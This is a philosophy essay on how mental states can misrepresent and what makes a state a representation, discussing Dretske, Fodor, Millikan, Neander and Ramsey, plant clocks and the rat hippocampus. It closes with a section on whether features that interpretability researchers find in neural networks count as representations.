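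Dretske later appealed to function. On this theory, a state represents C if learning or evolution recruited it to control some movement because it indicated C. If a state came to control when an animal approaches things because it indicated horses, it has the function of indicating horses. It fails to perform this function when a cow sets it off.

Dretske himself noticed a difficulty. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent in this case. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent it accurately, even though the bacteria die. Both descriptions seem correct, because the magnets helped the bacteria by indicating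 where there was little oxygen through the direction of the field.

Dretske replied in 1986 that a state has a determinate content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. The stimuli it relies on, such as magnetic fields and smells, then never form a complete list that the state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies, because it stops learning. The requirement also seems to rule out error in any perceptual system that a creature is born with. By 1988, Dretske no longer treated it as a condition on having content.

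Dretske's strict standard for indication also creates a problem. A state cannot be recruited for indicating horses unless it does indicate them, so if even one cow at night had triggered the animal's state during recruitment, the state could not have acquired that function. Fodor doubted that real creatures often meet this condition. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) also argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation, although parts of the failure suggest how to build a better theory.

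### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the problem without functions or a learning period. On his theory, a state represents horses if horses cause it and every other cause's link to the state depends on the horse link, but not the other way round. Mendelovici and Bourget explain this dependence by asking what would happen if each link broke. If horses no longer set off our animal's state, neither would cows at night. If cows at night no longer set it off, all 60 horses still would. The state therefore means "horse", and the 15 cows cause errors.

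This fits human thoughts quite well. A cow at night makes someone think of a horse because it looks like one, and presumably wouldn't if horses no longer made them think of horses. But the person takes the cow for a horse, and if that explains the dependence, we have explained the content of one thought by appealing to another thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories, attempts to pick out the right causes run a recurring risk of bringing in meaning in this way.

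In a simple animal, the dependence may not hold. Suppose the state responds to any large four-legged outline. An animal that stopped responding to such outlines would stop responding to both horses and cows at night, so both links depend on the outline and neither depends on the other. The outline would then be the best candidate for the content, and the cow would not cause an error. Mendelovici and Bourget report a similar objection, that horses affect the state only by producing patterns of stimulation in the animal's eyes, so on Fodor's theory the state might represent those patterns instead.

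### Millikan on what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan looks at what a state's consumer, meaning whatever uses the state, needs. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses are useful against leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and this determines what each call means. A leopard call is false if no leopard is nearby, whatever caused the monkey to make it.

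In an animal, the consumer, which is the system that uses a state, may be one that controls movement. Natural selection preserved this system because it did something useful on certain past occasions. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the condition it had to correspond to for the consumer to do this in the normal way. Suppose a lost foal uses the state to find its herd. Following horses has helped foals survive and following cows has not, so the state means something like "horse" and is false when a cow at night causes it. If a wolf uses the state to find prey, a cow will do as well as a horse, so the wolf's state may mean "large prey" and be true of the cow.

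The state need not be reliable, either. If horses caused only 10 of its 75 firings, it could still mean "horse", provided that foals survived because of occasions like those 10. This is an important advantage over Dretske's theory because many useful alarms are usually false. An animal loses little by fleeing from nothing, but it may die by staying put.

The main difficulty for Millikan's theory is that a consumer depends on many conditions. The foal also needs the horse to be healthy and no wolf to be standing beside it, and critics have argued that these conditions would become part of the content too. Paul Pietroski raises a different problem, using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things cause and that they enjoy. They climb a hill each morning to see red flowers or the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On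 Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf and a kimu walks towards it, then on her theory the kimu is mistaken about snorf, although it may never have seen one and could not recognise one if it did. Millikan accepts this result, but Pietroski thinks the kimu simply sees something red and likes it.

### The frog and the pellet

Egan's frog raises the same problem in a real animal. Its visual system helped it survive by detecting small dark moving things, which were often nutritious. Fodor thought that natural selection could not distinguish between detecting such things and detecting food if the two always occurred together. The usual reply is that selection can distinguish properties that occur together if only one of them helped survival. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, for example, but natural selection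 preserved them for the pumping. This reply does not help with the frog, because it got fed by detecting small dark moving things, so both properties help explain why the visual system survived.

Karen Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents the property its visual system was able to respond to. The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but could not respond to how nutritious something is. On her theory, the frog correctly represents a pellet as small, dark and moving. It can still make mistakes, since damage to the thalamus, a part of its brain, can make it snap at an experimenter's hand.

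| Proposed content | Small dark moth | Small dark pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Frog food" (Millikan) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Small dark moving thing" (Neander) | Right | Right | Wrong |

Each proposal allows for some error, so the frog's ability to make mistakes does not show which proposal is correct. Dennett and Papineau accept that a creature as simple as a frog may have no fully determinate content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to solve this indeterminacy problem and judges that it still lacks a satisfactory answer. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem either. The post is more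 optimistic about how much progress Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made.

The rejected match in V1 is at least as hard to classify as the frog's pellet. On Neander's theory, the neuron may have misrepresented nothing, because it responded normally to the pattern of light in the two eyes. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on what the later stages of vision need in order to function. They combine evidence to choose among several possible matches, so they can function even when some are false, as long as they select the right one. A rejected match might therefore be more like a suggestion than a false statement.

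### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp came together by chance to form an exact duplicate of him. On theories like Dretske's, Millikan's and Shea's, the duplicate's states have no content at first, because nothing in its past gave them functions. If it met a cow that night and cried "A horse!", it would not be mistaken. On Fodor's 1987 theory, it could already be mistaken, because content depends on what would happen if a causal link broke, and that does not depend on the past. In 1990 Fodor added that a state can be about horses only if horses have actually caused it at least once, so the duplicate could not make a mistake about horses until it had seen one.

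*Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers in which the Swampman case was the most important obstacle to their accepting a theory based on biological function. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. The copy's fuel gauge does not move when the amount of fuel changes. The gauge was never supposed to do anything, so it is not broken, though we might want to call it that. Millikan and Neander argue that people's intuitions about Swampman are no guide to the nature of content. Someone who knew no chemistry might similarly misclassify a liquid that looked like water.

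Dretske's reply is convincing for a fuel gauge and seems equally convincing for the neurons in the duplicate's V1, but it is less convincing for conscious experience. Many philosophers think that a physical duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious. If so, it would presumably seem to the duplicate that there was a horse in front of it, and it is hard to deny that the duplicate would be wrong. Dretske can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the duplicate is conscious. History is therefore a more plausible requirement for unconscious error than for conscious error.

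### Failing at something and being wrong about something

Even if a naturalist can explain failure, a consciousness-first philosopher can reply that failing is not the same as being wrong. A diseased heart fails to pump blood properly, but it does not misrepresent anything. Perceptual errors can occur when nothing is damaged, but that does not distinguish them from mere failures, since a healthy heart also fails to pump blood when there is none to pump. The heart's evolved function explains why we call this a failure, but it does not give the heart content.

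Millikan can answer that a heart does not have the right kind of function. Her theory requires a state that varies with some condition and a consumer that needs the two to correspond. But these requirements seem too easy to meet. The pineal gland secretes melatonin mainly at night, and other parts of the body use this hormone to regulate sleep. If someone takes a melatonin pill at noon, those parts respond as though it were night. On a theory like Millikan's, the hormone level apparently represents, falsely, that it is night. A naturalist could accept this, since the level does have something like a correctness condition. But anyone who finds it odd to say that the bloodstream is mistaken about the time has a reason to think that content requires something more.

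Error may also be possible without failure of function. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) considers states that are wrong in the same way nearly every time. She compares them to an exam that gives each person the same mark every time but does not measure what it is supposed to. If nothing really had the colours people see, for instance, someone who always saw their car as red would always be wrong, but the state would still be useful because they could use the car's apparent colour to find it in a car park.

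Tracking theorists have trouble allowing for states that are reliably wrong, because they take a state's content from the conditions in which it works well. A state that has always worked by tracking a surface's reflectance represents that reflectance, and so is right. On an evolutionary theory, the state could be reliably wrong only if the world had changed since our ancestors' time, perhaps because things used to have colours and then lost them. Even then, the content would shift in later generations to whatever the state now usefully tracked. Mendelovici thinks a theory of representation should not settle questions such as whether things have the colours we see. Otherwise we could prove that tomatoes are red just by observing that people see them as red and find this useful, without examining any tomatoes.

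She claims only that a theory should leave open the possibility that some states are reliably wrong, not that this argument shows that any are. Like her mismatch argument, this one is stronger for colour than for V1, where it is hard to see what could show that a perfectly working neuron was wrong every time.

### Accuracy without a function

Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that conscious experiences can be right or wrong without needing anything else to give them a standard. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal intentionality presents it, is an experience in which it looks as if there is something X-shaped in a certain place. The argument runs roughly as follows:

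1. Just by having this experience, a person is such that it looks to them as if something X-shaped is there.
2. If it looks that way to them, they are accurate if something X-shaped is there and inaccurate if not.
3. So the experience itself makes the person assessable for accuracy.
4. A state that makes someone assessable for accuracy in this way has intentional content.
5. So the experience has intentional content.

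An opponent could say that the accuracy comes from an interpretation that people always add to the experience, just as a mark on a map is accurate only because people take it to stand for something. Siewert considers several possible sources for such an interpretation and argues against each. It does seem strange to suppose that when something looks X-shaped to people, they must interpret the experience before they can be wrong about the shape.

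Brie Gertler objects that an experience's intentional content might give rise to its feel, rather than the reverse. Siewert's examples show that the two occur together, but she thinks he has not ruled out this explanation. Papineau would reject the first premise, because he thinks the feel of an experience does not represent anything beyond itself. Dretske could accept the whole argument and add that the experience is a tracking state.

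Siewert's argument supports only the weak theory, on which some intentionality is phenomenal. Nothing looks any way to a neuron in V1, so the argument cannot show that the neuron is accurate or inaccurate. But it does not rule out that the neuron could get a standard of accuracy from another source.

### Learning from mistakes

Fodor noticed another difference between people and frogs. Macbeth may be startled by an apparent dagger, but he can discover his mistake, whereas a frog cannot tell a fly from a pellet. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski develop this idea into an argument that some unconscious states really do represent.

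One argument begins with a student, Alice, who waits for her usual 9:05 bus, not knowing that the service ended the day before. Waiting will not get her to the university, but she is not being irrational. On this argument, the best explanation is that she has a false belief about the bus, and a similar explanation applies to a dog that looks in the garden for a bone its owner has taken away.

In some experiments on learning without awareness, people adapt to masked signals that they do not notice, for instance by holding back certain movements. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that if the mechanisms responsible work properly and represent the situation well enough, they will select actions that are likely to succeed. Sometimes these mechanisms work properly but select actions that are unlikely to succeed, so in those cases they do not represent the situation well enough.

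This conclusion does not show that a mechanism misrepresents its situation, because a mechanism that represents nothing also fails to represent its situation well enough. This is not a problem in Alice's case, since we already know that she has beliefs. For unconscious mechanisms, Bielecka and Miłkowski also need their claim that learning from mistakes involves correcting a misrepresentation.

They accept that not all correction gives a system intentionality. A Watt governor keeps an engine at a steady speed by reacting to changes in speed, but they deny that it represents anything. They also don't think that a neural network has intentionality just because training reduces its errors. In their view, a system must be sensitive to whether its own states are accurate, and a more advanced governor could achieve this by comparing two or more independent measurements of the speed.

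Suppose an engine is turning 100 times a minute and its two gauges read 100 and 80. A controller that compares them can detect that something is wrong. If a third gauge also reads 100, the controller can ignore the 80. But if the third gauge shares the second one's fault and also reads 80, the controller will ignore the only correct reading. The controller detects only disagreement among its own states. Disagreement is a sign of error only because each gauge is supposed to match the engine's speed, and that standard must come from something other than the comparison.

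Detecting errors can still help narrow down a state's content. Suppose our horse-detecting animal also smells whatever it approaches, and that the smell switches the state off for 12 of the 15 cows but for none of the horses. The state now stays on in 63 episodes. By the earlier formula, it shares about 0.80 bits with "horse" and only 0.47 with "horse or cow at night". "Horse" is now the better candidate by this measure, even though the animal is still sometimes wrong. This gives some support to Bielecka and Miłkowski, who take sensitivity to error as evidence of what a state represents.

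But a new disjunction fits even better. The state stays on for exactly the three cows that the animal fails to smell and the 60 horses. It therefore shares all its information, about 0.95 bits, with "horse, or cow at night that the animal fails to smell", and on that reading it is never wrong. We still need some other reason to prefer "horse", such as Millikan's point that only horses were useful to the animal's ancestors.

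Stereo vision nearly meets Bielecka and Miłkowski's standard, because it compares each match with evidence from a wider area and suppresses matches that do not fit. If this counts as detecting errors, it is an important difference between early vision and a Watt governor, and it gives vision scientists a good reason to call the rejected matches false. But Mendelovici can still say that error detection makes a tracking representation more sophisticated without making it intentional, since it does not make a depth present to anyone.

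### Is error necessary or sufficient?

A state can have content even if it has never been wrong. An animal that had met only horses could still have a state that meant "horse", provided that the state would have been false of a cow. Some thoughts, such as "I am thinking", are about something but cannot be false, so not every thought with content requires the possibility of error. But that possibility is probably necessary for having some of the concepts that make up thoughts, such as "cat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories points out that a representation could not apply to all and only cats unless it would be a mistake to apply it to a dog.

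Whether the capacity for error is sufficient for content depends on what counts as an error. If a state is in error whenever it fails to perform its function, error is not sufficient, because hearts can fail too. If a state is in error only when it represents things as they are not, error is sufficient, but only because the state must already have content to be wrong, so the ability to be wrong cannot be the source of that content. A naturalist has to find the source in whatever sets the standard of correctness, such as a history of use, and Mendelovici must show that this standard is not enough for genuine aboutness.

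## Detectors, models and what makes a state a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what a state has to do inside a system to count as a representation at all. He thinks philosophers have skipped this question when they argue over whether a frog's visual state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", since both sides assume that the state means something. The question matters to anyone who says that the states of early vision represent only in a lesser sense, because those states might not represent even in that sense.

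### The job-description challenge

Ramsey's job-description challenge requires cognitive scientists to show how a state functions as a representation and not merely as a cause. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, explains the challenge by imagining a specialist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. The specialist could tell us everything about how a kidney works, and we could still ask why any of it counts as representing.

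He starts from familiar representations such as maps, books and compass needles. We think of these as being about something and as capable of being wrong, and we expect their content to affect what they do. Maps work as representations because people interpret them. But nobody inside the head interprets brain states, so a theorist has to explain in mechanical terms how they work as representations. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, adds that a good answer must be neither too strict nor too loose. If nearly everything that responds to its surroundings counts as a representation, the claim that minds use representations tells us very little.

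In the comments on Piccinini's review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey complains that philosophers often think they have met this challenge when they have only explained how a state gets its content. Millikan, for example, holds that adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for them. She may be right about that function, but Ramsey doubts that preparing the body is a representational job, any more than filtering blood is.

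### Receptors as relays

A receptor, or detector, is a state that responds reliably to some condition. Neuroscientists often say such states represent whatever sets them off, as when they call a neuron in V1 an edge detector. Ramsey thinks a reliable response is not enough to make a state a representation. The immune system responds reliably to infections without representing them. Morgan illustrates the point with an automatic tap, whose infrared sensor turns the water on when someone's hands are near. The handle on an ordinary tap also turns the water on, and we can explain both taps without saying that anything in them represents a hand.

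On Dretske's theory, a state that responds reliably to something represents it only if the system recruited the state because of what it indicates. Ramsey replies with the example of a tree planted for its afternoon shade. The shadow's position depends on the sun's, and the gardener exploits this, but only to keep cool. If the gardener used the tree as a sundial, the shadow would represent the time. So a system can use a correlation without using it as information. Ramsey concludes that receptors are relays, like the firing pin in his rifle example. If relays counted as representations, he says, the claim that cognition involves representations would be a "remarkably boring thesis".

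Morgan points out that Ramsey's argument shows only that being a receptor is not enough to make a state a representation. A receptor might still be a representation for some further reason. Fruit flies, for example, have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. These neurons keep the fly cool, just as the tree keeps the gardener cool, but they might also inform the fly about where the heat is. The objection is fair, but anyone who thinks the neurons do both still has to explain what informing the fly consists in.

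### Maps and models

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out actions before performing them. Ramsey thinks that states which work as models do meet his challenge, even without a mind to interpret them. He describes a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the steering wheel, which takes the car round an S-shaped road. The car stays on the road because the groove has the same shape.

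States like the groove are structural representations. One structure mirrors another if we can pair each item x in the target with a part f(x) of the vehicle so that, for some relation R in the target and some relation S in the vehicle,

x R y ⇒ f(x) S f(y)

If one bend comes before another on the road, for instance, the matching part of the groove comes before the other part. But this is easy to satisfy. Morgan notes that a map of the New York subway might also mirror the connections among some of a person's neurons, and it does not represent them. Defenders of structural representation therefore add further conditions. The most demanding list, according to Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, is Paweł Gładziejewski's:

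- **Similar structure:** relations within the vehicle mirror relations within the target.
- **Guidance of action:** the system exploits this similarity when it acts on the target.
- **Use in the target's absence:** the vehicle can do its work without causal contact with the target.
- **Detectable error:** the system can detect when the vehicle is wrong.

Ordinary maps have all four features. People can use a map to plan a trip to a city they have never visited, and they find out it is wrong when it gets them lost. The thermostat and the rat's hippocampus compare as follows.

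| Condition | Metal strip in a thermostat | Map in a rat's hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Similar structure | Yes: the hotter the room, the longer the strip | Yes: connections between cells reflect distances between places |
| Guidance of action | The strip controls the heating, but perhaps not by means of the similarity | Yes, if the rat uses those connections to choose a route |
| Use in the target's absence | No: a strip shielded from the air no longer indicates its temperature | Apparently: cells for distant places can become active |
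| Detectable error | No | Apparently: the map changes after the rat goes wrong |

The second condition is the most important. Suppose a thermostat gives full heat at 15 degrees, low heat at 20 and none at 25, and that its metal strip measures 100, 101 and 102 millimetres at those temperatures. Now suppose the strip is made of a strange metal that measures 102, 100 and 101 millimetres instead. The order of the lengths no longer matches the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat works just as well if we connect each length to the right setting. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski use this kind of case to argue that receptors may mirror what they respond to, but that the mirroring does not help them function.

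The rat seems to be different, because the relations among its states do affect what it does. Suppose its food is 4 metres away by the left tunnel and 9 metres by the right. If something scrambled the connections between the rat's place cells, each cell might still fire in the correct place, but the rat could take the longer tunnel because its map made that one look shorter.

This assumes that rats plan with these cells. Before a rat moves, activity sometimes sweeps through the cells for places ahead of it, which looks very much like trying out a route. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto warn that researchers do not yet understand the mechanism well enough to be sure that the brain uses these sweeps to plan. The hippocampus is the best candidate for a map in the brain, but the evidence that it meets the third condition is incomplete.

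Ramsey thinks that classical theories of the mind, which explain thinking as operations on symbols, posit models like these, whereas theories based on networks of simple units mostly posit receptors. He argues that if the network theories are right, we might have to give up the idea that people have beliefs. He does not claim that they are right, and he describes himself as defending representation against "creeping deflationism". Piccinini holds nearly the opposite view, that models are not robust enough to account for representation on their own and that a complete theory will probably rest on something like Dretske's receptors.

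### Can a receptor meet all four conditions?

Facchin accepts Ramsey's view that receptors are only relays, and argues that structural representations have no better claim to be representations. He tries to show that some receptors satisfy all of Gładziejewski's conditions. If they do and are still only relays, then satisfying those conditions is not enough to make something a representation.

To show that the second condition is met, Facchin considers how the strip's length changes over time. If the room warms from 15 to 20 to 25 degrees, the strange strip must measure 102, 100 and then 101 millimetres, each at the right moment. If it measured 101 millimetres at 20 degrees, the thermostat would turn the heating off too soon. So the thermostat does depend on one structural similarity, between the sequence of lengths and the sequence of temperatures. Facchin thinks every receptor depends on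 a similarity of this kind.

Facchin turns to robots for the third and fourth conditions. One research group evolved a robot that tracked a moving target. When the target was out of sight, a touch receptor that fed its own noisy output back into itself made the robot turn around and search. Simon Bovet built another robot, which compared the input to each of its senses with the input that its other senses and movements led it to "expect", and the mismatch drove its motors. It learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. Facchin argues that this robot's receptors meet all four conditions, because they guide a search for a reward the robot has not yet reached and also register error.

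One of Facchin's examples is an imaginary smoke alarm. Some fires give off heavy fumes that stay near the floor after the fire is out, where a detector on the ceiling cannot register them. An engineer solves this by adding a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm is ringing and keeps it ringing for a while afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and also more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes even though the capacitor has no contact with them. The engineer can also add a timer and a heat-sensitive strip that switch the alarm off if there was never any heat. Facchin says that the capacitor then satisfies every condition on the list, although it is obviously just a battery.

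The argument about time is the weakest part of this. If each length of the strip occurs when its temperature does, the lengths will occur in the right order, but the thermostat gains nothing from that order because it responds only to the present length. A rat choosing between tunnels, by contrast, has to use a relation between two places, and it need not be at either of them. Shea makes a similar point about vervet monkeys. Even if higher-pitched alarm calls went with taller predators, the match would be of no use to the monkeys, because they would respond to each call separately. Facchin replies that the calls must still occur in the same order as the predators, but a monkey that reacts correctly to each call has no reason to compare one call with the next.

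A defender of structural representation can therefore insist that the system must use relations among its states, not just respond to each state. This requirement excludes the thermostat's strip but less clearly excludes the capacitor. Suppose the fumes from a ten-minute fire take twenty minutes to clear. If the capacitor ran down in five minutes, the alarm would stop while the room was still dangerous. Nothing from outside corrects the capacitor as it discharges, so the intervals between its states have to match those between the stages of the clearing fumes. This makes the capacitor a very crude model of the fumes as well as the alarm's power source.

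Accepting this result seems less of a problem than Facchin suggests. It does not imply that every switch and relay is a representation, and an engineer would have to think about the fumes to choose the right capacitor. Facchin objects that the timer and the strip cannot turn the capacitor into a representation, because they leave its operation unchanged. This is a good reason to doubt that detectable error belongs on the list, since a map that nobody ever checks is still a map, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the capacitor was already a model without them.

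### Clocks in plants

Morgan also thinks that receptors and structural representations are the same thing, but draws a different conclusion. A fuel gauge mirrors the amount of fuel in a tank in fine detail, while a low-oil warning light makes only one distinction. Both still measure something, and Morgan sees no reason to count only the gauge as a representation. Wherever one state varies reliably with another, their structures will be similar in some way, however simple. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel defines representation as a structural similarity that causal links sustain and that guides behaviour. Morgan argues that whatever fits this definition also fits Dretske's account of receptors, and vice versa.

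The thermostat again provides an answer, because a similarity can exist without the system using it. Morgan's example of biological clocks is harder to dismiss. Nearly all animals and plants have an internal rhythm of about 24 hours, which daylight synchronises with the sun. Some *Lavatera cretica* plants turn their leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and continue to do so for several days in complete darkness. *Arabidopsis* plants use their clocks to prepare a chemical defence before the insects that eat them become active.

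These clocks come close to meeting Gładziejewski's conditions. The stages of the rhythm mirror the stages of the day, and the intervals between them matter, because a clock that ran too fast would turn the leaves too early. The clock works while the sun is absent. When daylight returns at an unexpected stage, it resets the clock, which is at least a simple way of correcting an error. The 47-hour rhythm of a Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years, does not qualify, because it helps to regulate the fish's metabolism but does not follow anything outside the fish.

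Plants presumably have no minds, so Morgan concludes that structural representation cannot be what makes a state mental, even if the system must be able to use the representation when its target is absent. This would be a serious objection to explaining memory or imagination just by saying that the brain contains maps, but it is less serious for Ramsey. Morgan reports that Ramsey agreed, in conversation, that plant clocks might be structural representations, because Ramsey cares about whether a system uses something as an internal stand-in, which the toy car already did without a mind.

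The best defence, then, is to accept that plants have structural representations and give up the idea that only minds do. We do not usually think a pump is less of a pump because it is outside a living body. Artiga goes further, arguing that many detectors in animals, plants and even bacteria are genuine representations, and discusses examples such as the Venus flytrap, which closes when something touches the hairs on its leaves. That seems to bring back Ramsey's worry, since the hairs appear to trigger the leaves as a sensor triggers a tap.

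### Receptors in organisms

Scientists readily say that a frog's neuron represents a fly, but not that a firing pin represents a trigger. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, takes this as evidence that Ramsey has misdescribed their practice. On Akagi's account, scientists call a state a representation if something regularly causes it and it belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. Seeing something as an organism, in this sense, means attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that its behaviour serves those goals and that mechanisms inside it produce the behaviour.

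This restriction explains many of our judgments. We easily see a frog as an organism but find it very hard to see a gun as one. A frog's circulation does not qualify either, since it keeps the frog alive but does not produce its behaviour. Herbert, a robot that wandered round a laboratory at MIT collecting drinks cans, is a borderline case, and people who are willing to say that it wanted the cans will be more willing to say that it represented them. The frog's goals also give scientists a reason to describe its state as being about insects, which the frog can eat, even though pellets also trigger that state.

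But Akagi explains when scientists use the word "representation" and does not explain what makes that use correct. *Representation Re-construed* says so explicitly, and leaves open whether some further fact about representations justifies the practice. The account therefore does not answer Ramsey's original question. If a neuron in a frog and a sensor in a tap do the same sort of job, seeing the frog as an organism does not change the neuron's job. Akagi suggests that the word is useful because it picks out the description that matters to behaviour, and Egan could accept nearly all of this. For example, neurons in V1 both use glucose and respond to edges, and calling them representations of edges identifies the response to edges as what helps the animal to see.

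Rupert defends a similar restriction as a claim about representations themselves. He argues that receptors really represent when they contribute to intelligent behaviour within a system that has distinctively cognitive forms of processing. Facchin finds it unclear which forms those are. For example, predictive coding began as a way of compressing data, and many neuroscientists now use it to explain perception.

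Perhaps no single test will work. In *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, Klein and Clutton (2021) distinguish a representation's relation to the world, which they call esoteric semantics, from its meaning within a computational framework, which they call exoteric semantics. They identify three ways of looking to cognitive science for an answer to Ramsey's challenge. Two make the challenge easy to meet but uninteresting, and they think recent work has concentrated on those. The third requires examining how the two kinds of semantics interact in a particular theory. The answer may then differ from case to case, and in some of the cases they review the challenge is met. This fits the comparison between the thermostat and the rat, where whether a state counts as a representation depends on both what it correlates with and what the rest of the system does with it.

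### States that tell the body what to do

Most of this debate concerns states that might describe the world. Neuroscientists also say that the brain represents commands and goals, and Ward asks when that claim is justified. Here the counterpart of a mere receptor is a trigger, a state that reliably produces one specific kind of behaviour. For example, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle tends to contract. Ward denies that the firing represents an instruction to contract, just as the beating of the heart does not represent an instruction to distribute oxygen.

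On Ward's account, a state that directs action is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to some outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex might make the monkey grasp an object. The monkey may need to use different fingers or move its arm along a different path, depending on the object and on where its hand starts. If the same state can lead to whichever movement is needed, it helps explain why the monkey succeeds in varied conditions, and it represents grasping. The state would still represent grasping if the monkey happened to grasp in the same way every time, provided the monkey would have adjusted to an obstacle. The contribution has to be specific because some states, such as those that keep the monkey balanced, contribute to almost everything it does.

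This condition resembles the requirement that a map be usable when its target is absent, because in both cases the state is not tied to one particular input or output. Whether a state meets the condition depends heavily on how finely we distinguish behaviours. A heart can circulate blood at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if these are two behaviours, the heart seems to meet the condition. Ward suggests that the purposes of an explanation might settle which differences count, but admits that the same state could then be a representation in one context and not in another. The other suggestion is that two behaviours differ only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. This would avoid making representation depend on our interests, but Ward acknowledges that nobody has yet worked it out without circularity.

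Ward also accepts that many states neuroscientists now describe as commands would no longer be called that. This is not a decisive objection, since scientists themselves are unsure when to speak of representation. But it does mean that philosophers can't settle which states are representations just by reading what neuroscientists write.

### What the lesser notion concedes

The thermostat's strip and the sensor in the tap easily qualify as tracking representations in Mendelovici's sense. If Ramsey is right that these are only relays, then calling a V1 neuron a tracking representation may add nothing to saying that certain things cause it to fire and that its firing has certain effects. Searle would agree on this point. The two-kinds view is supposed to be more accommodating of cognitive science than Searle's, but for receptors the two would differ mostly in that Mendelovici lets scientists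 call them representations.

She could concede more by reserving the lesser notion for states whose relations to one another contribute to how the system functions. The disparity neurons in V1 then have a better claim than they first seem to. A single one looks like a receptor, but in models of stereo vision these neurons excite and inhibit one another in ways that suit a world where neighbouring points usually lie at similar depths and each line of sight usually ends at one surface. If we scrambled these connections, each neuron might still respond to its own disparity, but the system would choose the wrong matches. Morgan adds that early visual areas seem to become active when people imagine things, so some of these neurons may also work without a stimulus.

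On this narrower notion, the concession to vision science amounts to more than causation, but the notion also covers plants, Facchin's smoke alarm and Ramsey's toy car. This need not trouble Mendelovici, because she never claimed that tracking representations were mental. It is more awkward for a naturalist who thinks structure and use are enough for genuine aboutness. Such a naturalist must either say that the clock in a *Lavatera* plant is about the sunrise in the same sense that a person's thought can be, or find something the thought has and the clock lacks.

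## Do features in neural networks represent?

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, often report that part of a network represents something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the grammatical number of a noun. They call these parts features. We can ask whether features meet the lesser standard that V1 neurons seem to meet without settling whether any network is conscious. A feature might merely track something, or it might also work as a model of it.

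### How researchers find and label a feature

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and simple units called neurons transform the information already there. A neuron's output is a number called its activation.

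The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. Another is a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, their activity along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. To find a direction for some property, a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's activity.

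A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Each component adds activity along one direction, and the autoencoder finds these directions without anyone choosing the properties in advance. The components are not part of the first network, so at best they show where a representational vehicle might be.

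A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of components, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore collect the passages that activate a component most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To test this label, they can mark tokens in several passages, correctly in some and incorrectly in others, and ask a language model to use the label to judge which passages are marked where the component was active. A good score shows that the label predicts what activates the component, but not that the network uses the component.

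### Labels in networks with random parameters

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such scores show by applying the method to networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In some versions they replaced the trained parameters with random ones that had the same average and spread, and in another they used the network as it was before training. They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, sampled 100 components from each, and had a language model with 70 billion parameters write and test the labels.

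The random versions of the smallest model scored worse than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Only a control that replaced each token's usual input with fresh random noise scored close to chance.

This result is not so strange, because text is already orderly. If a word always produces the same input, a random network will pass on some trace of it, and an autoencoder can find a component that responds to that trace. Heap and colleagues found that components from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, even in later layers. In trained networks, later-layer components responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they tracked something more abstract. The label scores did not capture this difference between the two kinds of network.

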